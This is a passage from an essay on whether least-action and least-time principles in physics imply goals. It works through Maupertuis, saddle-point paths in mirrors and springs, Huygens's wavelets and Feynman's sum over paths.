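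Planck went further in a lecture on religion and natural science, dated May 1937 in *Vorträge und Erinnerungen* (Planck, 1949). He gave the example of starlight travelling to an observer's eye through layers of air in which its speed varies. The light always takes the quickest path, so he said its photons "behave like intelligent beings" and select the curve that brings them soonest to their goal. The wording comes from Frank Gaynor's English translation, as quoted in *photons select the path which will take them most quickly*, a web page by an emeritus professor of science education at Cambridge. The professor classifies the passage as figurative because a photon can't know in advance what materials it will meet.

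The word "like" supports that reading. But Planck also said in the lecture that theoretical physics had arrived at a form of causality with "an explicitly teleological character", which is a claim about the laws themselves. So he probably meant the intelligence as a comparison and the teleology literally, which is close to Leibniz's position. His example shows that a leading physicist who fully understood the mathematics could hold this view, but he doesn't explain why a law of this form should amount to a purpose.

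### One equation for planners and rays

The mathematical case is stronger than Planck's comparison. For each point *x* on the beach or in the water, let *T*(*x*) be the least time in which the lifeguard could reach the swimmer from *x*, and let *v*(*x*) be her speed at *x*. Choosing her direction at each moment to minimise the total time is a problem in *optimal control*. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman based his treatment of such problems on the rule that after the first step of a best route, the rest must be a best route from wherever that step ends. Leibniz had made much the same remark about the parts of a curve.

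Let the first step last a short time *h* and go in the direction *u*, an arrow of length one. It takes her to the point *x* + *hv*(*x*)*u*. By Bellman's rule, her least time is *h* plus the least time from the new point, provided that she chooses the best direction:

*T*(*x*) = min over *u* of [*h* + *T*(*x* + *hv*(*x*)*u*)]

The gradient ∇*T* is an arrow that points the way *T* rises fastest, and its length |∇*T*| is the rate of that rise per metre. For a very short step, *T* at the new point is *T*(*x*) + *hv*(*x*) *u*·∇*T*, where *u*·∇*T* is the rate at which *T* changes in the direction *u*. Subtracting *T*(*x*) from both sides and dividing by *h* leaves

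0 = min over *u* of [1 + *v*(*x*) *u*·∇*T*]

The lowest possible value of *u*·∇*T* is −|∇*T*|, which she gets by heading straight down the steepest slope of *T*. Therefore 1 − *v*(*x*)|∇*T*| = 0, or

|∇*T*| = 1/*v*(*x*)

Each metre she runs in the best direction on sand, at 6 metres per second, takes a sixth of a second off her remaining time, and each metre she swims in the best direction, at 1.5 metres per second, takes off two thirds of a second. The equation also gives the bend at the shore. Two nearby points on either side of the waterline have almost the same *T*, so *T* must change at the same rate along the shore on both sides. That rate is sin α/6 on the sand and sin β/1.5 in the water, and setting them equal gives the rule about sines. The derivation fails only where *T* has a crease, which happens wherever two different best routes take equally long. This was the case for the corgi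 Elvis when swimming straight to the ball would have taken exactly as long as going ashore.

Light obeys the same equation, and we can derive it without comparing any routes. Physicists describe a light wave, in simplified form, by the wave equation

∇²ψ = (1/*v*²) ∂²ψ/∂*t*²

where ψ is the strength of the wave and ∇² adds up its second derivatives in space. Try a wave of the form

ψ = *A*(*x*) cos[ω(*t* − τ(*x*))]

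where *A* is its height, ω measures how rapidly it oscillates, and τ(*x*) is the time at which a given crest reaches *x*. Differentiating twice in space produces a term with ω²|∇τ|² and several others with lower powers of ω. Differentiating twice in time produces a term with ω²/*v*². When the wavelength is very short compared with the distances over which the material changes, ω is so large that only the ω² terms matter, and they balance if

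|∇τ| = 1/*v*(*x*)

This is the *eikonal equation* of ray optics. Textbooks usually multiply it by *c*, the speed of light in a vacuum, which puts the refractive index *n* on the right. The rays cross the wave crests at right angles, as the lifeguard's route crosses the lines of equal remaining time.

The only difference between the two equations is that *T* is the time left before arrival, while τ is the time since departure. In ordinary materials light travels equally fast in both directions along a path, so we can remove the difference by putting the lamp at the target. If light moved at the lifeguard's speeds, a flash sent out by the swimmer would reach each point in the time the lifeguard would need to reach the swimmer from there. But this match holds only for the first light to arrive. The ray that reflects off the wall of the mirrored room also obeys the eikonal equation, even though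 it takes longer than the direct ray.

William Rowan Hamilton, who had worked on optics before he turned to mechanics, extended this picture to moving bodies in the 1830s, and Carl Jacobi developed it further. In Hamilton–Jacobi theory, action takes the place of time. Action is the kinetic minus the potential energy, added up over the duration of the motion. Suppose a planner can choose a ball's speed as well as its direction, and wants the ball to reach a fixed place at a fixed time with the least action. Each position and moment then has a number, the least action still to come. Bellman's rule for this number gives the Hamilton–Jacobi equation of mechanics, apart from a choice of signs. The planner's best velocity points in the direction in which the number falls fastest with distance, and its size is the rate of that fall divided by the ball's mass.

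The one-kilogram ball has to be back in the hand after two seconds. If it started slightly higher, the action still to come would be lower, at a rate of 10 joule-seconds per metre. The planner would therefore throw it upwards at 10 metres per second, which is also the speed that brings a real ball back after two seconds. For bodies that all have the same energy, the equation looks like the one for light, except that momentum replaces 1/*v*. That is why the puck's path on the ice bends the opposite way from the lifeguard's. In some longer motions the action is stationary but not least, so the motion no longer matches what a planner who wants the least action would choose.

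### From a shared equation to a goal

The comparison between the lifeguard and the ray is therefore exact within the limits of ray optics. Every term in the equation for one has a counterpart in the equation for the other, so anyone who solves the planning problem has also solved the optical one. However, premise 3 of the four-step argument requires that anything with this structure has a goal, and that doesn't follow from the derivation.

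A heap of sand can correctly chart the quickest ways off a table, but few people would say that it is trying to leave. When a table holds as much dry sand as it can, the heap's surface slopes at about the same angle everywhere, so its height *H* obeys |∇*H*| = constant, which is the lifeguard's equation with a steady speed. The height at each point is proportional to the time that someone walking at that speed would take to reach the nearest edge of the table.

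Defenders can answer that they always meant their case to rest on successful prediction as well as structure. Prediction was Dennett's test for the chess computer, and if it is enough to justify talk of goals there, it should justify such talk about light as well. An observer who knows where a ray starts and ends and how fast light travels in between can plot its course by supposing that it aims to save time. The same assumption predicts the paths of Elvis and of people tracing routes on a screen less accurately. The ray never fails, but that does not count against giving it a goal. As McDonough points out, we would still explain a missile's flight by its target even if the missile never missed.

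This way of thinking has even led to a discovery. Fermat's assumption committed him to a slower speed of light in water than in air, which Descartes's followers denied. Experiments by Hippolyte Fizeau and Léon Foucault finally proved Fermat right in the middle of the nineteenth century. Leibniz's principle doesn't share the credit, because he had framed it to work even if light were faster in water. Still, by asking which path would get the light there soonest, Fermat got right something that the best-known mechanical theory of the day got wrong. Anyone who thinks that prediction is all there is to having a goal will find it hard to explain why a chess computer has one but a ray of light doesn't.

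## Whether physical paths are really optimal

Fermat derived his result by assuming that light takes the path of least time. In a 1744 paper, Pierre-Louis Maupertuis claimed that nature as a whole minimises a quantity called action. If he was right, premise 1 of the four-step argument, that physicists can restate the laws of physics as optimisation, is true in a strong sense, because all of nature minimises a single quantity. Over the next century, physicists kept the equations of motion but abandoned the claim that action is always minimised.

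### A budget for nature

Van den Abbeel (2017), in *The Tension Between the Mathematical and Metaphysical Strands of Maupertuis' Principle*, sets out the puzzle about Fermat's ray that Maupertuis started from. Light entering water does not take the shortest route, so why should it take the quickest, when there is no reason to prefer time to distance? Maupertuis decided that light instead minimises the "quantity of action", meaning speed multiplied by distance, added up along the path (and multiplied by mass, for bodies that have it). He thought it natural that moving something heavier, faster or further should require more action. He took nature's economy with action as a sign of God's wisdom.

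On this definition, a fast stretch adds more action than a slow one of the same length, so Maupertuis derived the refraction law that fits the puck on the ice rather than the lifeguard. This matched his view, shared with Descartes, that light travels faster in water than in air.

Veldman argues that the claim required three things: action had to be something nature could use up, nature always had to use the minimum, and the rule had to cover every physical process. Each requirement sounds possible in words, but Maupertuis and his ally, the mathematician Leonhard Euler, ran into trouble when they tried to satisfy all three with one formula.

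A currency needs a zero, and paying has to differ from being paid. Euler noticed that action has neither feature, since one can flip its sign or add a constant without changing any solution. The formula also turns into something else on inspection. Distance is speed multiplied by time, so

∫*mv* d*s* = ∫*mv*² d*t*

and the right-hand side adds up what Leibniz called living force, which he believed nature conserves. The mathematician Patrick d'Arcy could therefore ask whether nature was supposed to be minimising its action or conserving it.

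Collisions were a worse problem for Maupertuis, because comparing paths doesn't help to find how fast two bodies move after a crash. He instead minimised the sum of each body's mass times the square of its change in speed. If a one-kilogram lump of clay moving at 4 metres per second sticks to an equal lump at rest, and they move off together at speed *v*, the sum is (4 − *v*)² + *v*². This is lowest at 2 metres per second, which is the right answer, but the calculation compares final speeds, not routes. For a lever, he minimised yet another quantity to find the pivot position at which two weights balance, though Veldman remarks that the pivot is there only if an experimenter chose to put it there.

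Euler tried to rescue the scheme by proving that the rule for balance and the rule for motion are the same. His proof assumed that if nature is sparing at each instant, it must also be sparing over a whole motion, which is not a theorem. Even then, the quantity he minimised was a constant *minus* the action, so the action itself was a maximum. Euler wrote that the difference between a maximum and a minimum is "of no consequence in Nature itself", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nature economises.

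Other historians attribute Maupertuis's defeat to the general philosophical campaign against final causes, helped by Voltaire's satires of him, or to a single counterexample, the concave mirror. Veldman's best evidence against the first view is the 1754 *Encyclopédie* article by the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert. D'Alembert disliked final causes and could have dismissed Maupertuis on principle, but he mostly goes through the formulas, and objects that one can combine space and time in any number of ways and call each combination action. Experiment had little to do with the defeat. Nobody in the dispute doubted that the formulas gave the right answers, and Fizeau and Foucault did not overturn the assumption that light travels faster in water than in air until about a century later.

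I would trust this account more for d'Alembert than for Euler, whose change of mind Veldman infers largely from his silence after 1753.

Euler never retracted anything in print, and Maupertuis never gave up the idea that nature is economical. Still, the point explains why Lagrange and Jacobi kept the equation but dropped that idea. Van den Abbeel quotes the historian David Beeson, who says more bluntly that "nothing is being saved" in the mathematics.

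### The longest way by a round mirror

The concave mirror deserves a closer look, because it shows what light does when "least" fails. Take a circular mirror of radius 1, with a lamp and an observer on one diameter, each 0.6 from the centre and on opposite sides of it. Let θ be the angle, seen from the centre, between the observer and the point where the light strikes the mirror. The length of a route with one bounce is

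*L*(θ) = √(1.36 + 1.2 cos θ) + √(1.36 − 1.2 cos θ)

At the end of the diameter, where θ is 0°, the route's length is 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.00. It rises to 2.12 at 30°, 2.27 at 60° and 2.33 at 90°, midway between lamp and observer, then falls back to 2.00 at the other end. The length is stationary only at the midway points and the ends of the diameter. If the lamp and the observer are too small to get in the way, light takes all of these routes, which are the longest and shortest with one bounce, and none of those in between.

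D'Arcy showed why the midway route is the longest by using the ellipse that has the lamp and the observer as its foci and passes through the midway point. Every route that bounces off this ellipse has the same length, 2.33. The round mirror touches the ellipse at the midway points and otherwise lies inside it, so every other bounce gives a shorter route. A flat mirror that touches the round one at the midway point otherwise lies outside the ellipse, so the same bounce gives the shortest route. The ray takes the same path in both cases, and whether that path is the longest or the shortest depends on parts of the mirror that the ray never touches.

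*A High-Speed CGH Calculation Method for Mirror Images on Bézier Surfaces* (2026) computes holograms of reflections in curved mirrors. It finds each reflection point by searching for a minimum path length, but notes that Fermat's principle also allows maxima and saddle points. In the round mirror, this search would find the ends of the diameter and miss the midway reflections.

Gray and Taylor (2007) point out in *When action is not least* that no ray takes the longest possible path, because adding wiggles always makes a path longer. The midway route is longer than nearby routes made of two straight segments that meet at a bounce, but shorter than nearby routes with wiggles. It is therefore a *saddle*, like the middle of a mountain pass, which is the lowest point along the ridge and the highest point on the road across it.

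Defenders of optimality are right about the first light to reach the observer. It travels straight along the diameter, a distance of 1.2, and no route is quicker. But the later light takes a slower route and obeys the same law, as it did in the mirrored room.

### A weight on a spring

Saddles also turn up in mechanics, without any mirrors. Consider a one-kilogram weight on a spring, with no friction, and let ω measure how fast it oscillates, so that a full period lasts 2π/ω. Its action over a time τ is

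*S* = ½∫(*ẋ*² − ω²*x*²) d*t*

where *ẋ* is short for d*x*/d*t*. Add a wobble η that is zero at the start and at the finish. The first-order change vanishes, as it did for Feynman's ball. What remains is the *second variation*, which for a spring is the entire change:

*S*[*x* + η] − *S*[*x*] = ½∫(η̇² − ω²η²) d*t*

Any such wobble is a sum of sine waves that fit between the two ends. A wave of height *a* with *n* half-cycles is η = *a* sin(*n*π*t*/τ). Over a whole number of half-cycles, sine squared and cosine squared both average one half, so this wave changes the action by

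(*a*²τ/4)(*n*²π²/τ² − ω²)

The contributions of different waves simply add. If τ is shorter than half a period, π/τ is larger than ω, every contribution is positive, and the true motion has the least action. If τ is longer, the wave with one half-cycle lowers the action, while waves with many half-cycles still raise it. For a spring with a period of two seconds and a wobble 10 centimetres high, the changes in joule-seconds are:

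| Duration | One half-cycle | Two half-cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | +0.037 | +0.185 |
| 1 s (half a period) | 0 | +0.074 |
| 1.5 s | −0.021 | +0.029 |

*Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action* (2021) gives an elementary proof of the same limit, which is that the action is guaranteed to be a minimum if and only if the motion lasts less than half a period.

Half a period matters because weights that leave the same point at different speeds all meet again after that time. Gray and Taylor call the first such meeting of neighbouring motions the *kinetic focus*, and show that the action is a minimum for a motion that ends before it and a saddle for one that continues past it. They compare this to a rubber band stretched over a slippery ball. If someone pulls the band aside, it snaps back if it covers less than half of a great circle, but slides round to the shorter path if it covers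 more than half.

They also prove that the action of an ordinary particle is never a true maximum, because adding fast, tiny wiggles to the path increases the kinetic energy and hardly changes the potential energy. Lagrange got this wrong, and the same error appears in about two dozen textbooks. Glick objects to premise 1 on the grounds that a stationary action can be a maximum. For ordinary mechanics he should have said "saddle point", but the objection works just as well with that correction.

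A thrown ball's path has the least action, however long the ball stays up, because its weight near the ground is the same at every height. Motions that start together at different speeds therefore keep separating and never meet again. The same is true near the top of a smooth hill, where the force pushes neighbouring motions apart. A path can be a saddle, with more action than some nearby paths and less than others, only if a force brings neighbouring motions back together, as in a spring or a bowl. Stability therefore tends to prevent a minimum, although the lecture note *stationary action* describes an audience that refused to believe in saddles and argued that stability must guarantee a minimum. A marble rolling away from the top of a hill has the least action for as long as it stays on the crest, while a marble that keeps returning to the bottom of a bowl soon stops having the least action.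 Yet people are tempted to describe the marble in the bowl as having a goal.

### More than one action for the same motion

So far the action itself has stood still while its status changed. But the motion does not fix the action either. Let a puck of mass 1 slide on a frictionless table, held by springs so that it oscillates equally fast in the *x* and *y* directions. The *Lagrangian*, *L*, is the quantity that one adds up over time to get the action. The usual choice is kinetic minus potential energy:

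*L*₁ = (*ẋ*² + *ẏ*²)/2 − (*x*² + *y*²)/2

Feynman's argument, applied to one coordinate at a time, turns any Lagrangian into equations of motion by the rule d/d*t*(∂*L*/∂*ẋ*) = ∂*L*/∂*x*, and likewise for *y*. Here it gives *ẍ* = −*x* and *ÿ* = −*y*. Now try

*L*₂ = *ẋẏ* − *xy*

Varying *x* gives *ÿ* = −*y*, and varying *y* gives *ẍ* = −*x*. These are the same two equations in the opposite order, so every motion that makes one action stationary also makes the other stationary.

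As scores, however, the two have little in common. A puck swinging along the *x* direction gets zero from *L*₂ at every moment, however hard it swings. Measuring position along the diagonals, with *u* = (*x* + *y*)/√2 and *w* = (*x* − *y*)/√2, shows what is going on:

*L*₂ = (*u̇*² − *u*²)/2 − (*ẇ*² − *w*²)/2

This is one spring's Lagrangian minus another's. A brief wobble along the first diagonal raises the action and a brief wobble along the second lowers it, so the true motion is a saddle over any duration, however short. Anyone who thinks the puck is minimising something has to explain why it is minimising the first action rather than failing to minimise this one.

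Reversing the sign of *L* also leaves the motion unchanged, because a stationary point of *S* is also a stationary point of −*S*. The ball that returned to the hand after two seconds had an action of about −33.3 joule-seconds, the lowest of any available path. With the sign reversed, the same path has an action of about +33.3 joule-seconds, the highest available. Physicists who used the opposite sign convention would speak of the principle of most action and make the same predictions.

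There are less artificial examples. *Duality of the Principle of Least Action* shows that a single orbit satisfies both the fixed-travel-time and fixed-energy principles, though the quantity added up is different in each. *Path integrals from classical momentum paths* finds that the kinetic part of an ordinary system's energy allows a minimum for one form of the action and a maximum for another.

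Kinetic minus potential energy is the most convenient choice, and quantum theory gives some reason to prefer it to *L*₂, since the two lead to different quantum predictions. A defender could insist that it is the natural choice, but convenience to physicists is a poor reason to call low values good for the puck. Similarly, in the theory of choice, many utility functions can fit the same behaviour.

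### Friction and the Helmholtz conditions

Not every equation of motion comes from an action. In 1887 the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz worked out what an equation must be like if it does. For a body with coordinates *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, velocities *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and forces *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, where each force equals mass times acceleration, his conditions come down to

∂*f*ᵢ/∂*v*ⱼ + ∂*f*ⱼ/∂*v*ᵢ = 0

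∂*f*ᵢ/∂*q*ⱼ − ∂*f*ⱼ/∂*q*ᵢ = ½ d/d*t*(∂*f*ᵢ/∂*v*ⱼ − ∂*f*ⱼ/∂*v*ᵢ)

for every pair *i* and *j*. The first condition rules out forces that speed a body up or slow it down in proportion to its velocity, though it allows a magnetic force, which only pushes sideways. When the forces depend on position alone, the second rules out a force field that swirls, so that a body carried round a closed loop could gain energy on every lap.

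Both rest on the fact that mixed second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation. An equation of motion is a first derivative of the action with respect to the path at some moment. So if nudging the path on Monday changes the equation for Tuesday, nudging it on Tuesday must change the equation for Monday by the same amount. Friction breaks this symmetry because its effect depends on which moment comes first.

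A weight on a spring that moves through oil obeys

*mẍ* + *cẋ* + *kx* = 0

where *k* is the stiffness of the spring and *c* the strength of the friction. The force contains the term −*cẋ*, so ∂*f*/∂*v* is −*c*, and the first condition fails unless the friction is zero. Euler had seen in 1744 that the principle needs forces that conserve energy.

There is a way round. Multiplying the whole equation by *e*^(*ct*/*m*) changes none of its solutions, and the new equation does come from a Lagrangian:

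*L* = *e*^(*ct*/*m*)(½*mẋ*² − ½*kx*²)

Such a multiplier always exists for a single coordinate, but the mathematician Jesse Douglas showed in 1941 that there may be none for two or more. So friction does not always rule out an action, but the weighting it requires is strange. If *c*/*m* is 1 per second, each second of the motion counts 2.7 times as much as the second before it, only because this gives the correct equation. *When action is not least for systems with action-dependent Lagrangians* (2022) studies a broader kind of principle, in which the rate at which action builds up depends on how much has already built up. For the weight in oil, this principle gives the same weighted total, apart from a constant factor.

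If the oil is thick enough to stop the weight overshooting, the weighted action is a true minimum however long the motion lasts. This seems to support premise 1, but the minimised quantity doesn't match the goal one would surely attribute to the weight, which is to reach its resting point. The potential energy ½*kx*² enters the action with a minus sign, so being far from the resting point *lowers* the total, even though the weight creeps towards that point.

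The same difficulty affects a fallback that Veldman considers on Maupertuis's behalf, that nature only *tends* towards a minimum and that exceptions are unstable, like a weight balanced above its pivot. Marbles do settle at the bottom of bowls, but they minimise potential energy there, not action, and they settle only because of friction. Without friction, a marble would roll back and forth for ever.

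Feynman's remark that friction disappears at the microscopic level is a fair answer to the charge that the principle fails. But the action then belongs to the marble, the bowl and the surrounding air together, down to the last molecule, rather than to the marble alone. The fundamental laws pass Helmholtz's test, which is a real discovery about nature because many conceivable laws would fail it. However, the laws that pass share a symmetry in how one moment bears on another, and a law can have that symmetry without optimising anything.

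### Short stretches and stationary paths

The best defence of "least" so far is that we can state the law entirely in terms of minima, provided we apply it piece by piece. Gray and Taylor show that, with the usual action, every sufficiently short stretch of a true motion has the least action, even when the motion as a whole is a saddle point. Conversely, a path whose short stretches all have the least action is a true motion.

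This reply justifies the word "least" for short stretches of a path, but it doesn't show that the whole path is optimal. Someone who walks three quarters of the way round the equator takes the shortest line across every short stretch but walks three times as far as necessary, so we would not say she had found the best route. To conclude that the whole path is optimal, a defender would need Euler's rejected assumption that economy in the parts guarantees economy in the whole. The reply also depends on using the usual action. If the sign is reversed, every short stretch has the *most* action, and with *L*₂ even the shortest stretch of the puck's motion is a saddle.

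The other reply is that the goal is stationary action rather than least action. This is roughly Leibniz's position, since he cared whether a path was the most determined one, not whether it was long or short. It accounts for all the cases above, because the midway reflection in the round mirror and the spring's motion after half a period are both stationary, and changing the sign of the action makes no difference to which paths are stationary.

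But stationarity gives no ranking. It separates the actual path from the others without saying that any of them is better or worse, and Aristotle's requirement that an end be in some way the best has nothing to apply to. A determined defender can supply a ranking by scoring each path on how far it departs from being stationary. For a particle in one dimension with potential energy *V*, the score might be

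∫(*mẍ* + d*V*/d*x*)² d*t*

which is zero for the true motion and positive for every other. Now the actual path really is the best, always, with no saddles. Unfortunately the same trick works for the weight in oil, with (*mẍ* + *cẋ* + *kx*)² under the integral, and for any other equation one cares to write down, including those that Douglas showed to have no action at all. The score measures how badly a path breaks the law of motion, so a thing that scores perfectly has achieved nothing beyond obeying that law.

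## Whether a mechanism displaces the goal

A law about whole paths seems to require foresight, even if those paths are stationary rather than minimal. One of Descartes's followers raised this objection within months of Fermat's announcement. Physicists have since found mechanisms that produce the path without foresight, and philosophers disagree about whether a process with such a mechanism can also have a goal.

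### The complaint about foresight

Claude Clerselier, who had published Descartes's letters, put the case for Descartes in *Clerselier a Fermat*, a letter of 6 May 1662. Fermat had assumed that nature acts by the shortest and simplest ways. Clerselier called this a moral principle, not a physical one. He argued that it could not cause anything, because nature would need knowledge to act on it, and nature acts by necessity, "without foresight, without choice".

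Clerselier's sharpest argument concerns a ray that leaves a point M in the air, enters the water at N and ends at H. From N, light takes equally long to reach every underwater point on the circle that is centred on N and passes through H, so minimising the time from N onward does not single out H. To pick out H, he wrote, the ray would have to remember that it had left M with orders to look for the quickest way there.

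Clerselier then made peace while conceding little. He wrote that nature always does everything it can, so whatever route it takes is the quickest possible given all the causes at work. This makes every path optimal by definition, as does a score that measures only how well a body obeys its law of motion. Fermat replied that he had never claimed to be in nature's confidence, and had only offered a little help with the geometry. In a 1664 letter, *Fermat a M. de*, he recalled that Descartes's followers had marvelled at reaching one truth by two opposite routes, and had left posterity to judge between them.

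In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), the mathematician Henri Poincaré made the same complaint about matter. A particle confined to a curved surface, with no other force acting on it, follows the shortest line along that surface. Poincaré objected that the principle of least action makes the particle seem to know where we want to take it, foresee how long each route would take, and choose the most convenient one. He wanted the law stated without replacing efficient causes with final ones.

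Feynman turned the complaint into a question about light: "Does it smell the nearby paths, and check them against each other?" Glick quotes this question to show how hard it is to see a variational principle as a principle of nature, but leaves out Feynman's answer, which Nautilus reports as "yes, it does, in a way". Feynman gave the same answer for particles of matter in *A special lecture*. By "smelling" he meant a physical process, and the earliest account of it is older than Newton's laws of motion.

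### Huygens's wavelets

In 1678 the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens proposed that every point a light wave reaches becomes the source of a new, small wave. A lamp sends out spherical crests that expand. Far from the lamp, a small piece of a crest is nearly flat and moves at right angles to its surface, in the direction of the ray.

Suppose such a piece comes down on a pond at a slant, with its ray at an angle α of 60.6° to the vertical. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond in air and 22.5 in water. When the left end of the crest touches the water at a point A, the right end still has 30 centimetres to travel before it touches the water at a point C.

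A nanosecond later the right end arrives at C. By then the wavelet from A has spread into the water as a half-circle with a radius of 22.5 centimetres. The crest struck the point midway between A and C half a nanosecond after it struck A, so the wavelet from there has a radius of 11.25 centimetres. The wavelet at C is just starting. The new crest is the straight line through C that touches all these half-circles. It lies flatter than the old one because the wavelets travel more slowly in water.

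The new ray is at right angles to the new crest, at an angle β to the vertical. The line AC is the longest side of two right-angled triangles, one in the air and one in the water. The side opposite α is the 30 centimetres that the right end of the crest travelled, and the side opposite β is the 22.5-centimetre radius of the wavelet from A. Therefore

sin α = 30/AC and sin β = 22.5/AC

and dividing one by the other gives

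sin α / sin β = 30/22.5 = *v*₁/*v*₂

This is Snell's law, which gives a β of about 41°. The construction does not involve comparing routes or specifying where the light will end up.

It also answers Clerselier's objection. His circle around N is in effect a Huygens wavelet, and he was right that the light at N does not favour any one point on it, since the wavelet spreads equally towards them all. The ray's direction comes from the neighbouring wavelets, which line up with this one along a single crest. The tilt of the arriving crest supplies the information that Clerselier thought the ray would have to remember.

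Each new crest marks the furthest that the light can have travelled by that time. The light that first reaches any spot in the pond has therefore taken the quickest path there, whether or not anyone is looking from that spot. Huygens proved that his refracted rays take the least time, but he treated this as a separate result. In 1809 the physicist Thomas Young criticised Pierre-Simon Laplace for finding it remarkable that Huygens's theory agreed with Fermat's principle, when the principle follows directly from the theory.

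Huygens could not properly explain why the wavelets have a visible effect only where they touch their common line. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin-Jean Fresnel explained that this happens because wavelets interfere, reinforcing one another where crest meets crest and cancelling where crest meets trough.

### Adding up every path

Feynman applied the same idea to matter in 1942, developing a suggestion that the physicist Paul Dirac had published in 1933. Consider a particle that starts at one place and time and may turn up at another. Every conceivable path between the two gets an arrow, called an *amplitude*, and all the arrows are equally long. An arrow's direction, or *phase*, is the angle

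*S*/ħ

in radians, where *S* is the action of the path and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. To find the probability that the particle arrives, one lays the arrows head to tail and squares the length of the total:

probability ∝ |Σ *e*^(*iS*/ħ)|²

Here *e*^(*iS*/ħ) stands for an arrow of length one at angle *S*/ħ, and Σ means a sum over all the paths.

Most of the arrows cancel. Where the action changes steadily from one path to the next, the arrows turn steadily too. For example, if each arrow is turned 60° from the one before, any six in a row form a closed hexagon and add up to zero.

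Near a stationary path the action hardly changes, so the arrows point in nearly the same direction. For example, suppose the stationary path is in the middle of 21 neighbouring paths, and the phase differs from the middle one's by 10° for the nearest path on each side, 40° for the second, 90° for the third, and so on, growing with the square of the distance. The middle seven arrows then add up to 5.8 arrow lengths out of a possible 7, while the outer 14 add up to only 2.0 out of a possible 14. MIT's *Fermat's principle of least time* illustrates the same cancellation for light, and notes that an obstacle placed away from the quickest path hardly dims the light at its destination.

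For something as heavy as a ball, a small change in path turns the arrow many times. A path that peaks at 5.1 metres has only 0.013 joule-seconds more action than the one-kilogram ball's true path, which peaks at 5 metres, but its arrow turns about 2 × 10³¹ more times. The arrow stays within half a turn of the true path's only if the peak is within about a hundredth of a proton's width of 5 metres. This is why the ball appears to follow a single path. In the limit where ħ goes to zero, only a path with δ*S* = 0 contributes.

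This sum gives no more weight to a path with low action than to one with high action. Reversing the sign of *S* reverses every angle and leaves the length of the total unchanged. The corresponding sum for light, in which travel time sets the phase, explains why light takes the slow midway route off a round mirror as well as the short ones. The sum over paths explains why stationary action is the relevant condition, which the classical principle only stipulates.

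The other paths still matter. Feynman pointed out that when obstacles leave light only a few neighbouring paths, it spreads out instead of keeping to a line. This is *diffraction*, and matter does it too. Blocking some of the outer paths can also make the others reinforce one another. Suppose we block all 14 outer paths in the example except the fifth, eighth and tenth on each side. The arrows of those six point within 30° of one another and add up to 5.8 arrow lengths, as much as the seven in the middle. A diffraction grating, a surface ruled with fine, regular lines, uses this principle to send some of the light along routes that would normally cancel out.

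That is hard to explain by a goal of saving time, because some of the light takes slow routes while the quickest one is still open. If somebody ropes off parts of the beach that a lifeguard wasn't going to use, she will still enter the water where she had planned to. So the mechanism does more than restate Fermat's principle, because it also predicts when light will violate the principle.

### Whether the quantum derivation defeats teleology

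In *Causation in Science* (2018), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem concludes that quantum theory gives least action an explanation that "completely defeats the teleological interpretation". Michael Stöltzner had reached a similar conclusion in 1994. Ben-Menahem does not spell out her reasoning, so Glick reconstructs it in four steps:

1. We can derive the principle of least action as a limiting case of Feynman's sum over paths.
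2. So we should regard the principle as a consequence of the sum over paths.
3. The sum over paths has no teleological implications.
4. So the principle of least action has none.

Glick finds problems at almost every step of the derivation. He points out that Planck's constant is small but not zero, so the limit is an idealisation, and he wonders whether "action" means the same thing in both theories. These worries carry little weight here because they apply equally to many other cases where a new theory explains the success of an old one. Glick grants that physicists widely accept such explanations.

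He has a better objection to the word "consequence". If two theories agree about balls and planets, their agreement alone does not show which explains the other. The sum over paths had to agree with least action there, or experiments would have refuted it. Calling the sum over paths more fundamental assumes what Ben-Menahem has to prove, if "fundamental" means that it does the explaining.

Still, the relation is less symmetric than Glick suggests. The sum over paths reduces to the principle of least action as ħ goes to zero, but diffraction patterns can't be derived from δ*S* = 0. Glick answers that least action is more general in another respect, because it applies to any possible law of motion, while the sum over paths belongs to quantum theory. That claim is too strong, since Jesse Douglas found equations of motion that can't be derived from any action.

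Glick's best reply is that even if the derivation runs in one direction only, a derived principle can still describe a real dependence. Few philosophers now think that only fundamental laws describe what is real. The pressure of a gas, for example, results from how its molecules move, and it can still burst a balloon. If the dependence that a principle describes is teleological, deriving the principle from something else doesn't make the dependence any less teleological.

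He also doubts that the sum over paths is a mechanism. When ripples meet on a pond, we can trace what causes each new crest. But Feynman's paths run through *configuration space*, an abstract space in which each point gives the positions of all the particles. For ten particles, it has 30 dimensions. Unless this space is physically real, "interference" between paths is a metaphor. Feynman seems to have treated the paths as a means of predicting measurements. On that reading, his derivation explains why least action works but gives no causal account that could replace an explanation by purpose.

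One could respond by treating a system's possible paths as real. Terekhovich (2015), in *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action*, proposes that they all occur together in a "possible" realm, and that the path with the least action becomes actual because it has the most of what Leibniz called essence. Terekhovich himself says that physicists generally regard the paths as tools for calculation. Saddle points are also a problem for his ranking, because in those cases the actual path does not have the least action.

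Glick's doubt about configuration space is much weaker for light. Huygens's waves spread through ordinary space, and sound and water waves bend at boundaries for the same reason light does. The light ray, the usual first example, therefore has a mechanism of the kind Glick accepts as causal, but it is less clear that the thrown ball does. Ben-Menahem was writing about the principle of least action, but her conclusion looks safer for Fermat's principle.

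### Two forms of one law

Many physicists would say that least action never had any metaphysical content, so there was none for quantum theory to remove. Lagrange held this view, and Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam shared it in *Variational Principles in Dynamics and Quantum Theory* (1968). They held that the choice between a rule for each instant and a rule for whole paths "depends on convenience alone", and dismissed attempts to find more in the action principle as "metaphysical daydreams".

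*A special lecture* explains informally why the two forms agree. Every tiny piece of a least-action path must also have the least action. Over such a piece, only the local slope of the potential energy matters, and that slope gives the force. A rule about the whole path therefore becomes a rule about the force at each point.

Terekhovich collects several replies to this deflationary view. Physicists can derive the equations of motion from least action as well as the other way round, so derivation alone does not show which is basic. Deducing something also does not always explain it, since we can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Most laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, which is a reply to some critics' objection that a later event cannot cause an earlier one. According to Terekhovich, Planck saw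 final and efficient causes as two equally good ways of looking at the same thing.

So the equivalence of the two forms gives no reason to prefer efficient causes to final ones. But it does mean that, in classical mechanics, the goal-based form makes no predictions of its own. No experiment could distinguish a ball aiming at stationary action from one pushed along by forces.

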